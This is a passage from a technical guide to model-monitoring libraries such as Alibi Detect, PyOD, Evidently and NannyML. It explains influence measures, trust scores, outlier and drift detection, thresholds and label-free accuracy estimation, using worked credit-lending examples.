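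If the gradients of two cases point in the same direction, a parameter change that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. Seldon's *Similarity* page derives a measure of this:

k(z, z′) = g(z′) · g(z) / ‖g(z)‖²

Here g(z) is the gradient for case z. If a small parameter change alters the error on z by ε, it alters the error on z′ by about ε × k. Alibi also offers a plain dot product, g(z′) · g(z), and a cosine version, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients.

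The dot product and the cosine can rank training cases differently. Suppose a model has two parameters and the explained case has the gradient (1, 0). Training case A has the gradient (0.9, 0.1) and case B has (5, 5). The dot products are 0.9 and 5, so B ranks first even though A points in almost the same direction as the explained case. The cosines are 0.99 and 0.71, so A ranks first. Seldon cites research by Hanawa and colleagues in which the dot product's top matches did not always belong to the same class as the explained case, while the cosine's very probably did. Seldon's example code uses the dot product, so that setting is worth changing.

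The method needs a gradient for every training case. Alibi can compute the gradients in advance, which makes each explanation faster but uses a lot of memory. For 10,000 cases and a model with a million parameters, the gradients take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Seldon's examples use a random sample of the training data to save time.

The measure describes how one more small update on a training case would affect the finished model. It does not show what the model would have predicted without that case, so a high rank does not establish that the case caused the prediction. Alibi will also rank any cases the user supplies, including ones the model never trained on. The top matches can help an engineer find mislabelled data, but a lender could not show them to an applicant without disclosing other customers' records.

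### Representative cases

*ProtoSelect* summarises a dataset with a small number of real examples, called prototypes. Each prototype covers the cases within a fixed distance of it. A good set has few prototypes, and they cover many cases of their own class and few of other classes.

Finding the best set takes too long on large datasets, so Alibi adds one prototype at a time. According to Seldon's *ProtoSelect* page, each candidate's score is the number of newly covered cases in its class, minus the number of cases it covers in other classes, minus a fixed penalty. A candidate that covers 12 new defaulters and three borrowers who repaid would score 9 minus the penalty. The search stops when every remaining score is negative. The default penalty, one divided by the number of cases, is too small to stop the search while any candidate still has a net gain of one case. In practice, the covering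 distance and the user's limit determine the number of prototypes. Alibi can choose the distance by testing how well the prototypes classify other data.

In Seldon's *Alibi Explain v0.7.0* announcement, ProtoSelect needed more prototypes to represent the cars than the aeroplanes in a set of labelled photographs, which suggests that the car pictures were more varied. ProtoSelect summarises data without querying the served model, but a user could learn about the model by supplying its predictions instead of the true labels.

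### Trust scores

A classifier usually gives a confidence figure with each prediction, but that figure can be high when the prediction is wrong. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a check that uses labelled training cases instead:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose an application is 2 units from the nearest past defaulter and 6 units from the nearest borrower who repaid. A prediction of default gets a trust score of 6 / 2 = 3, and a prediction of repayment gets 2 / 6 = 0.33. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the most isolated cases in each class so that they do not distort the score.

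Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five standard datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They sorted test cases by score and checked how often the model was right about the highest-scoring cases and wrong about the lowest-scoring ones. The trust score consistently separated right from wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a neural network to higher accuracy.

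The trust score did much worse on images. On three image datasets it gave little or no improvement over the classifier's confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on a fourth, with 100 classes, essentially negative. Distances become less informative as dimensions increase, because even the nearest cases are far away. Measuring distances between the network's internal values, or compressing those values to 20 dimensions, made little difference. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that uses both a case's neighbours and the classifier's own output, including its confidence.

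The trust score has two other limits. The theory behind it guarantees agreement only with the best possible classifier, which can still be wrong about the true outcome. If 30% of applicants with only missed payments default, even the best classifier will predict repayment for all of them, and a high trust score cannot identify the 30%. The score is also a ratio, so an application 20 units from one class and 60 from the other gets the same score of 3 as the earlier example, although it is ten times as far from any known case. An outlier detector is the right tool for finding such inputs.

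Alibi's other confidence measure, the *linearity measure*, tests whether the model is approximately linear around an input. It compares the model's output for a weighted average of several inputs with the same weighted average of their outputs. The smooth credit model, 0.10 + 0.20m + 0.10d + 0.40md, gives 0.10 for an applicant with neither problem and 0.80 for one with both, which averages 0.45. At the midpoint, where m and d are both 0.5, the model gives 0.35. The gap of 0.10 comes from the interaction between the features.

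A large gap suggests that a linear explanation such as LIME's may be unreliable for that input. It is weaker evidence about whether the prediction is correct, because a perfectly linear model can still make wrong predictions.

### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender could instead use a model that people can read directly. The best-known example in InterpretML is the *explainable boosting machine*. For a yes/no outcome, it computes the log-odds, a rescaled probability, as a sum:

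log-odds = constant + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and the last sum covers a limited number of feature pairs. The software learns these terms by adding many small corrections, so a curve can take almost any shape. The auditor can see the whole model by plotting every term. Because the plots show the model's own terms, they match what it computes, have no sampling error and require no background data.

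The drawback is that the lender has to replace its served model and test whether the new one is accurate enough. This form also cannot represent an effect that depends on three or more features together. For a refusal notice, the lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

Readable models do not solve the problem of correlated features either. If missed payments and high debt always occurred together, the boosting machine's curves would accurately show how it divided the effect between them, but no one could tell from the data whether that division was right.

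## Detecting unusual inputs

An outlier detector finds inputs that are far from all known cases, which the trust score can miss. In Alibi Detect, using one takes four steps:

1. Fit the detector to normal data, usually the data that trained the served model.
2. Set a threshold, using a sample of data.
3. Compute an outlier score for each new input.
4. Flag the input if its score is above the threshold.

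Fitting the detector doesn't require examples of outliers, which are scarce in labelled form. But as Klaise and colleagues point out, the detector trains on a task that only approximates detecting outliers. An autoencoder, for instance, trains to reconstruct normal data, and this training doesn't test how well it detects outliers.

### How detectors compute a score

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input is from the centre of the data, taking into account how the features vary together:

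d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ holds the average of each feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records each feature's spread and its relation to the others. Suppose income and requested loan amount have a correlation of 0.6, and the lender rescales both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both gets a d² of 5. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations below average and whose loan request is two above gets a d² of 20, although checks on single columns would treat the two applicants alike.

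Alibi's version works online. According to Seldon's *Mahalanobis Distance* page, it starts with no information about the data and learns as requests arrive, so its early output is poor unless users warm it up on past data before deployment. Every call that scores data also updates μ and Σ, even the call that sets the threshold. A burst of strange requests can therefore shift the centre towards them and make later ones look normal. Alibi can limit this effect by clipping extreme values before each update.

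An *isolation forest* uses many trees to separate each input from the rest of the data by random splits. Each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and a random split point between that feature's lowest and highest values. Suppose a tree's sample contains applicants aged 20 to 70 and one whose form gives an age of 190. If the first split is on age, it has a 71% chance of falling between 70 and 190 and isolating that applicant. An applicant of 45 would usually take many more splits to isolate. The score depends on the average number of splits over all the trees, and fewer splits indicate an outlier. Seldon's default is 100 trees, each built from at most 256 cases, so the method takes little compute. Because each split uses one feature, unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to isolate than a single extreme value.

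An *autoencoder* reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the mean squared difference between an input and its reconstruction can serve as the outlier score. Averaging over a whole image can hide a small defect. If the error is 0.5 on the 5% of pixels that show a scratch and 0.01 elsewhere, the average is about 0.03, below the threshold of 0.1 in Seldon's example code. Alibi can instead average only the pixels with the largest errors. Averaging the worst 20% gives a score of about 0.13, so the detector flags the image.

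A *nearest-neighbour* detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training case. With k = 1, a single mistake in the training data is enough to make a repeat of that mistake look normal, so a larger k is safer. Alibi can combine the scores from several values of k, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.od.pytorch.knn* page. The technical reference describes this method, but Seldon's table of recommended detectors omits it.

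For a series of measurements over time, such as requests per minute, the question is whether a value is unusual for its moment. The *spectral residual* method, described on Seldon's *Spectral Residual* page, works in stages. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the series into waves of different frequencies, and takes the logarithm of each wave's strength. It then subtracts a moving average across frequencies, so that only the frequencies that stand out from their neighbours remain. Transforming back gives a "saliency map", which is high at surprising moments. The score is the relative difference between this map and its own moving average:

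score(t) = [ S(t) − average of S near t ] / average of S near t

If the map's value is 0.6 at a point where its moving average is 0.2, the score is 2. The method handles only one series at a time, but Alibi's Seq2Seq detector, a neural network that reconstructs sequences, can handle several together.

### Coverage in Alibi Detect and PyOD

Seldon recommends ten outlier detectors for particular kinds of data. PyOD, the specialist library, offers 61.

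| Data | Alibi Detect | PyOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 7 | More than 40 |
| Images | 5 | Any table detector, run on embeddings |
| Time series | 4 | 7 |
| Text | None | Any table detector, run on embeddings |
| Graphs | None | 8 |
| Audio | None | Table detectors on acoustic features, and an autoencoder |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a pre-trained neural network produces to represent an input. Converting text to embeddings and then running a detector on them worked better than training detectors directly on text in a benchmark of 19 methods and eight datasets that PyOD cites. PyOD's graph detectors and one of its time-series methods don't suit a served model because they can score only the data they were fitted to, so a team would have to refit them for each new request.

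PyOD is the better choice for finding outliers in text, graphs or audio, and for comparing many methods on tabular data. Alibi Detect has the advantage of also including drift and adversarial detectors with a similar interface.

### Setting the threshold

Alibi Detect can infer an outlier threshold from a sample if the user states what percentage of the sample is normal. According to Seldon, the default is 95%, which sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the sample exceeds. Seldon's example with computer-network traffic uses a sample known to contain about 5% outliers. A lender rarely knows the percentage of outliers in its sample, and if the sample is entirely normal, the default will flag about 50,000 ordinary requests in every million.

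Even a much stricter threshold can produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are true outliers. A detector that catches 90% of the outliers and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests raises 10,890 alerts, of which only 900, about 8%, are real.

| Ordinary requests flagged | False alarms | All alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
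|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,850 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,899 | 47% |

The table makes the strict settings look better than they are, because a higher threshold usually also catches fewer outliers. If only 100 of the million requests were outliers, fewer than 1% of the alerts in the middle row would be real.

PyThresh, a companion to PyOD, computes a threshold from the outlier scores, so the user does not have to guess how many outliers there are. A threshold computed this way can't account for how serious a false alarm or a missed outlier is for the lender. Basing the threshold on how many alerts staff can check may be more useful. If they can handle 1,000 per million requests, the threshold would be the score that 0.1% of recent requests exceeded.

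### When foreign images look more likely

Another approach is to estimate how probable each input is. A *generative density model* learns the distribution of its training data and assigns a likelihood to any input. A service could then withhold predictions for inputs with a low likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that detecting unusual inputs by their low likelihood under a generative model can fail completely. A model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on photographs of house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model rated the house numbers as much more likely. A model trained on pictures of clothes likewise rated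 handwritten digits (1.833) as more likely than new pictures of clothes (2.958). Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than new photographs of house numbers.

Part of the reason is that simple images get high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, and house numbers are simpler than photographs of dogs. The paper's score, which corrects for complexity, detected out-of-distribution images much better than likelihood alone.

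The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the related problem that normal data usually have less than the maximum likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would miss it. Other researchers put more weight on estimation error, meaning that the models give high likelihoods to regions where the true probability is close to zero.

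Alibi Detect's remedy is a *likelihood ratio*. The user trains one model on the original data and a second on copies in which random pixels have new values. The random changes destroy the shapes but leave much of the background, so the second model mostly learns the background. The score compares the two:

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Plain background pixels are likely under both models, so they largely cancel out in the ratio. In Seldon's example with clothes and handwritten digits, ordinary likelihoods did not separate the two sets because both consist largely of black pixels. The ratio identified the digits as outliers. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of datasets. The user also has to choose how many pixels to change without knowing what future outliers will look like.

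Newer models have the problem too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. It detected nature photographs from outside its training data reasonably well but failed badly on images of textures. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same paradox in speech synthesis models.

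Researchers have proposed several fixes. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect out-of-distribution data better than fully trained ones. However, Nalisnick and colleagues had found that stopping training early did not remove the effect. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) estimates the likelihood of an encoder's output instead of that of the raw pixels.

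Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a memory bank of normal examples and distorts it more if it is less similar to them. Normal inputs then get higher likelihoods than unusual ones, even if the density model receives meaningless noise in place of the image. This suggests that most of the method's ability to detect unusual inputs comes from the comparison with normal examples. A nearest-neighbour detector makes that comparison directly, so it is worth trying before training a density model.

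### What current benchmarks show

Researchers call inputs from outside the training distribution *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. As Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, explain, the OpenOOD benchmark divides them into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the normal classes, and far-OOD inputs, which differ more. The distinction matters a great deal in the results of *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions:

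| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC | Foreign images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97 | 0.01% |

AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that the detector rates a random foreign image as more unusual than a random normal one. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Even a high AUROC, such as 91.8, does not account for how rare outliers are. If 1,000 of a million images were foreign in the way CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10, this detector would catch about 627 of them and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alerts would be real.

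Methods that detect unusual inputs well among everyday photographs often do markedly worse on medical and industrial images, according to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). One common method measures the Mahalanobis distance from a neural network's internal values for an input to the nearest class. Krumpl and colleagues found that the most useful layer of the network varied with the data. When they used sample outliers to weight the layers, the weights changed with the sample. Their own method combines several layers and needs only normal data.

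Some methods also detect only certain kinds of outlier well. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a method called Residual was excellent at detecting inputs very different from normal data but weak on similar ones, while several other methods showed the opposite pattern. A team should therefore test a detector on several kinds of outlier from its own field, including some that resemble normal data, and leave at least one kind out of tuning.

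### Inputs altered to mislead the model

Adversarial inputs are harder to detect because the changes are often too small for a person to notice, and an outlier detector may give the altered inputs ordinary scores. Alibi Detect has two detectors that use the served model's predictions instead.

The first method uses an autoencoder trained so that the served model gives the same prediction for an input and its reconstruction. Reconstruction tends to remove deliberate changes to the input, so a large difference between the two predictions suggests tampering. The second method, model distillation, trains another model to imitate the served one and flags inputs on which they disagree. Seldon lists the autoencoder method for tables and images, and distillation for tables, images, text and time series.

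Many published detectors of this type worked well against existing attacks but failed when researchers designed new attacks to defeat them. The adversarial test images that Seldon supplies come from two known attacks on a single image classifier. A detector should at least catch these, but doing so does not show that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. These detectors can add some protection against reused attacks, but a service with determined opponents, such as a fraud filter, should not depend on them.

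### What to do with a flagged input

Klaise and colleagues argue that a service should not use a model's predictions for outliers. The service can reject the input, pass it to a person or, if it has to answer anyway, log the case for later review.

Rejection works best for obvious errors. A simple range check can catch an age of 190 without a detector, and an online form can ask the applicant to correct it. In the example with a million requests, rejecting every flagged request would turn away 9,990 ordinary ones to stop 900 outliers. An alert is also not a good reason for a lender to refuse credit, because an unusual application is not necessarily risky.

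Passing alerts to a person avoids those refusals but takes time. At three minutes each, the 10,890 alerts would take about 545 hours, including 500 spent on ordinary requests. PyOD can also abstain when the detector's verdict is very uncertain, and a service could send only those cases to staff. Klaise and colleagues suggest that explanations can help a reviewer decide whether to trust the prediction for a flagged input. Reviewers should be careful with attributions here, because many attribution methods query the model on further inputs that may be just as unusual.

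Logging alerts takes the least effort, and some systems can do nothing more. In the design Klaise and colleagues describe, the detector receives a copy of each request while the model answers it, so an alert does not hold back the prediction. Staff can check a random sample of logged alerts to estimate how many are real. Estimating how many outliers the detector missed is much harder. In the example, the 100 missed outliers are about one in 10,000 of the roughly 989,000 unflagged requests, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none.

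## Detecting drift in live data

A drift detector compares a batch of live data with older data to look for changes in the population. An outlier detector can miss such a change because it scores one input at a time, and every input may still look ordinary. For example, if a lender's applicants go from mostly low debt to mostly high debt, no single application is strange, but the model is now working on a different population.

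### Three kinds of drift

Seldon's *Drift Detection* page sorts drift by which probabilities change. Here X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | More applicants have high debt, but each group defaults at its old rate |
| Label shift | P(Y), the share of each outcome | P(X given Y) | More patients have pneumonia, but the disease causes the same symptoms |
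| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Possibly the inputs | Applicants with only missed payments start to default 60% of the time instead of 30% |

The categories overlap, and label shift usually changes P(Y given X) as well. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia have a cough, as do 10% of other patients. When 1% of all patients have pneumonia, about 8% of those with a cough have it. If an outbreak raises the overall share to 5%, the share among patients with a cough rises to about 32%. A model trained before the outbreak would underestimate their risk, even though the symptoms of pneumonia haven't changed.

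A test on the inputs can detect covariate shift. When the true labels are unavailable, Seldon suggests checking for label shift by testing the model's predictions instead. Neither test can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### The steps of a drift test

Most of Alibi Detect's drift detectors work on batches:

1. Set aside a reference sample, usually data from the same source as the training data.
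2. Collect a window of live data, such as the last 1,000 requests.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions if the data have many. Even a small greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels has 40,000.
4. Compute a statistic that measures how much the two samples differ.
5. Convert it to a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. Raise an alarm if it is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

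The third step can use an autoencoder, a linear projection or the served model's own outputs. If the reduction needs training, Seldon advises training it on data outside the reference sample. Otherwise it may fit peculiarities of the reference cases, and the detector will then flag ordinary live data as different. Another option is to reduce each case to one number, the served model's uncertainty about its prediction. This focuses the test on changes likely to affect that model.

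For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) statistic:

D = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_live(z) |

F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less. If 40% of reference applicants and 48% of live applicants earn £30,000 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other income, D is 0.08. For categorical features, a chi-squared test compares the number of cases in each category instead.

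Single-feature tests would miss the change in the earlier sales-channel example, where each problem's share stayed at 20% but the overlap rose from 4% to 20%. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole cases:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference cases, y and y′ are live cases, and the kernel k measures how similar two cases are. A common kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The scale σ usually comes from the median distance between cases.

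Suppose the kernel gives 1 for identical applicants, 0.5 for applicants who differ in one feature and 0.25 for those who differ in both. The average similarity is about 0.706 among the old applicants, 0.760 among the new ones and 0.720 between the groups. MMD² is 0.706 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.720, or about 0.026. It would be zero if the two populations were the same.

To test whether 0.026 could be due to chance, the software pools the samples, randomly reassigns cases to "reference" and "live", and recomputes the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a larger value than the real split. Large samples require a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases.

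### Training a model to find the difference

A *classifier-based* test trains a new model to tell reference cases from live ones, then checks it on cases it has not seen. If nothing has changed, the model can do no better than guessing. On 1,000 unseen cases, half from each sample, guessing would get 527 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of drift. Alibi Detect's "spot-the-diff" detector restricts the classifier so that its weights show engineers which features distinguish the two samples.

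A *learned-kernel* test keeps the MMD formula but trains the kernel on part of the data to maximize the test's chance of detecting a difference. Seldon cites Liu and colleagues, who show that the classifier test is a special case of this one and that training directly for detection works better in practice. Both tests train on some of the data, which leaves less for the test itself and makes them slower to set up.

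### An early comparison of the tests

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting drift, and Alibi Detect's documentation still draws on that comparison. The study used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. It altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class, and making adversarial changes. It varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, then tested for drift at the 5% level with between 10 and 10,000 images. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

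| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output probabilities, with a KS test on each | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder, with MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not run |
| Raw pixels, with MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Not run |
| Predictions of a classifier trained to separate old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

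The best method overall was one of the simplest. It runs KS tests on the outputs of a classifier that the team already has. The KS tests did about as well as MMD, even with a strict correction for running several at once. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With the classifier's outputs, 20 images were enough to detect 54% of large shifts, but detecting the same share of small shifts took 10,000 images.

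The tests also found drift that nobody had deliberately introduced. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits are supposed to be a random split, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was far beyond what chance would explain, but it did not harm the classifier. In another dataset, the training and test images showed objects from opposite sides. The tests detected this too, and the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

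The study covers images and mostly artificial changes, so its ranking may not carry over to a lender's tables.

### Sample size and repeated testing

For samples of n and m cases, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm). The threshold falls as the samples grow:

| Cases in each sample | Gap that triggers an alarm, one feature | Gap after correcting for 20 features |
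|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0082 |

With 100,000 cases in each sample, the test flags a rise from 40% to 41% in the share of applicants earning £30,000 or less. The change is probably real, but few lenders would want an alert about it. With 100 cases in each, the same test will usually miss a rise from 40% to 50%. A p-value measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change is, so a test on a busy service's data can flag very small changes.

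The right-hand column corrects for testing many features at once. If a team tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But the threshold for 1,000 cases rises from 0.061 to 0.082, so the detector will miss some changes it would otherwise have caught. When features are correlated, the correction is stricter than it needs to be. If all 20 features were identical, the overall chance of a false alarm would be 0.25%. Alibi Detect also offers a milder correction, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

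Neither correction covers repetition over time. A single daily test at the 5% level will average 18 false alarms a year.

Evidently avoids part of the sample-size problem by switching methods. According to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, from the company behind the library, the defaults for tables depend on the amount of data:

| Column | Up to 1,000 rows | More than 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
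| Numerical | KS test, p-value below 0.05 | Wasserstein distance of at least 0.1 |
| Several categories | Chi-squared test, p-value below 0.05 | Jensen–Shannon distance of at least 0.1 |
| Yes/no | Z-test of proportions, p-value below 0.05 | Jensen–Shannon distance of at least 0.1 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and Evidently divides it by the feature's standard deviation. A threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to moving every income by a tenth of a standard deviation. More data make the estimate more precise without reducing the size of shift needed to trigger an alert, so this measure suits a large service better than a p-value does. However, the 0.1 threshold is only a convention, and a shift of that size could be trivial for one feature and serious for another.

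By default, Evidently reports dataset drift only when at least half the columns have drifted. That makes false alarms rare, but in a dataset with 20 columns, ten must drift before the alert goes off, and a model that depends mainly on one of them could fail long before then. The drift tests also ignore empty values, so a column that is suddenly 60% blank may pass. Evidently AI recommends a separate check for missing values, and a team using the defaults should add one.

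### Testing after every request

Batch tests require choosing a window size. A large window delays the response to a sudden failure, and a small one makes the test unreliable. Alibi Detect's *online* detectors instead update the test statistic with each new case. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their results are strongly correlated, and an ordinary p-value no longer gives the true false alarm rate.

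Users of an online detector therefore set an *expected runtime*, the average number of cases between false alarms when nothing has changed. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, describe how Seldon's detectors meet that target:

1. Draw many simulated streams from the reference data, in which there is no drift by construction.
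2. Set the first threshold so that the desired share of streams exceeds it. For an expected runtime of 1,000, that share is one in 1,000.
3. Discard the streams that raised an alarm, and set the next threshold from those that remain.
4. Continue until the window contains only cases that have been through the maximum number of tests. From then on, the threshold stays the same.

The third step accounts for the overlap between windows. In simulations with targets between 128 and 1,024 cases, the detectors' average runtimes were within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods were typically off by 15–25%. Cobb and colleagues also used tissue scans from three hospitals as reference data and set an expected runtime of 5,000 scans. The detector ran for 4,949 scans on average when nothing had changed, and raised an alarm after about 53 when the scans came from a fourth hospital.

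This is good evidence that the false alarm rate can be trusted, provided the reference data really represent normal operation. But Seldon recommends having about ten times as many reference cases as the expected runtime. A lender that receives 500 applications a day and will tolerate one false alarm a month needs an expected runtime of 15,000 applications, and ideally 150,000 past applications as reference data. A service with a million requests a day would need 300 million reference cases for one false alarm a month, so it would have to test only a sample of its traffic.

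### Allowing for expected changes

Some real changes in live data are routine. For example, a wildlife camera records different animals at night than during the day, so an ordinary test that compares one night's images with a full year's will raise an alarm every night. Making the detector less sensitive would stop these alarms but also hide changes that matter.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the user name a *context*, such as the time of day, that is allowed to change. The test computes an MMD that compares only cases with similar contexts, such as night images with night images, and averages the result over the contexts in the live window. It then raises an alarm for owls at noon but not at night. The random shuffling must also account for context, so the software estimates from each case's context how likely it is to be a live case, and reassigns the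 labels with those probabilities.

In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary tests raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false alarm rate at the stated level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried the test on photographs in six broad categories, using the deployed model's predictions as the context. It detected drift better than ordinary MMD when one or two categories had changed, and equally well when three or more had.

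The user has to choose the context carefully, because the test is designed not to flag changes that the context explains. Suppose the context is time of day and the model is less accurate at night. If the share of night images doubles, accuracy will fall, but the detector will not report drift.

### Recent tests of the detectors

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, using tools including Alibi Detect and Evidently. One method was the population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring that sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin between two datasets. With the usual threshold of 0.2 and no drift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, and on between one and two days when it had 200. A batch of 50 puts only about five cases in each of ten bins, so the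 shares vary a lot by chance.

Singh then shifted everyone's age gradually over ten days, with 200 cases a day:

| Method | Days with false alarms, out of 30 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Classifier-based | 0 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0–0.4 | 0% | 0% |

MMD can fail in this way because it compares all 14 features together, and a change in one can be masked by the others. It is suited to detecting changes in how features combine, so a team with tabular data should run single-feature tests alongside it.

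The study is less useful on corrections for multiple testing. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, and the corrected level for 14 features should be 0.0036, not the stated 0.007. Fourteen unrelated KS tests at the 5% level would raise false alarms on about 15 days out of 30. The reported rate is much lower, so the software had probably already applied a correction.

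*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared Alibi Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, a library that scores single images, on aerial photographs. The drift reduced one network's accuracy from 98% on its original dataset to 84% on photographs from another. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better with larger windows. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS, did well even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance needed more. Alibi Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's. The single-image methods mostly took under a millisecond per image but separated the two datasets poorly, with an AUROC between 71 and 77.

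These results do not show which library is more accurate. The detection rate counts only windows that had drifted, so a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. An earlier benchmark, D3Bench, compared three open-source tools. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that D3Bench found Evidently best at general drift detection and NannyML best at finding when a shift happened and how it affected accuracy.

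### Estimating accuracy without labels

Teams usually want to know how accurate a model is, and drift is a poor indicator of accuracy. In 2020, Klaise and colleagues named the link between drift and accuracy as a main open problem. NannyML addresses it by estimating accuracy instead of testing for drift.

For classifiers, the library uses *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE). NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* explains that if a model's probabilities are correct, its expected error rate can be calculated from them. For example, a lender that accepts an applicant with a 10% predicted risk of default has a 90% chance of being right. Averaging these chances over all recent applicants gives the estimated accuracy. Similar calculations give other measures, such as the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

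In the credit model, the chances of a right decision are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for the three accepted groups and 0.80 for the refused group:

| Situation | CBPE estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups equally common, risk figures right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% of applicants have only missed payments, 10% in each other group | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Four groups equally common, but those with only missed payments now default 60% of the time | 0.80 | 0.725 |

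The middle row shows covariate shift, where CBPE estimates how far accuracy has fallen, which a drift detector cannot do. The bottom row shows concept drift. CBPE misses this fall because the model's probabilities have not changed, a limit that NannyML states plainly. Because of how it works, CBPE also cannot report an accuracy below 50% for a yes/no model with a cut-off of 0.50, however bad the model has become.

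The method makes three other assumptions:

- The probabilities must be *calibrated*, meaning that of all cases given a probability of 0.90, about 90% turn out positive. Many models' scores are not, so NannyML checks them against labelled reference data and adjusts them if that helps. These data must not come from the training set.
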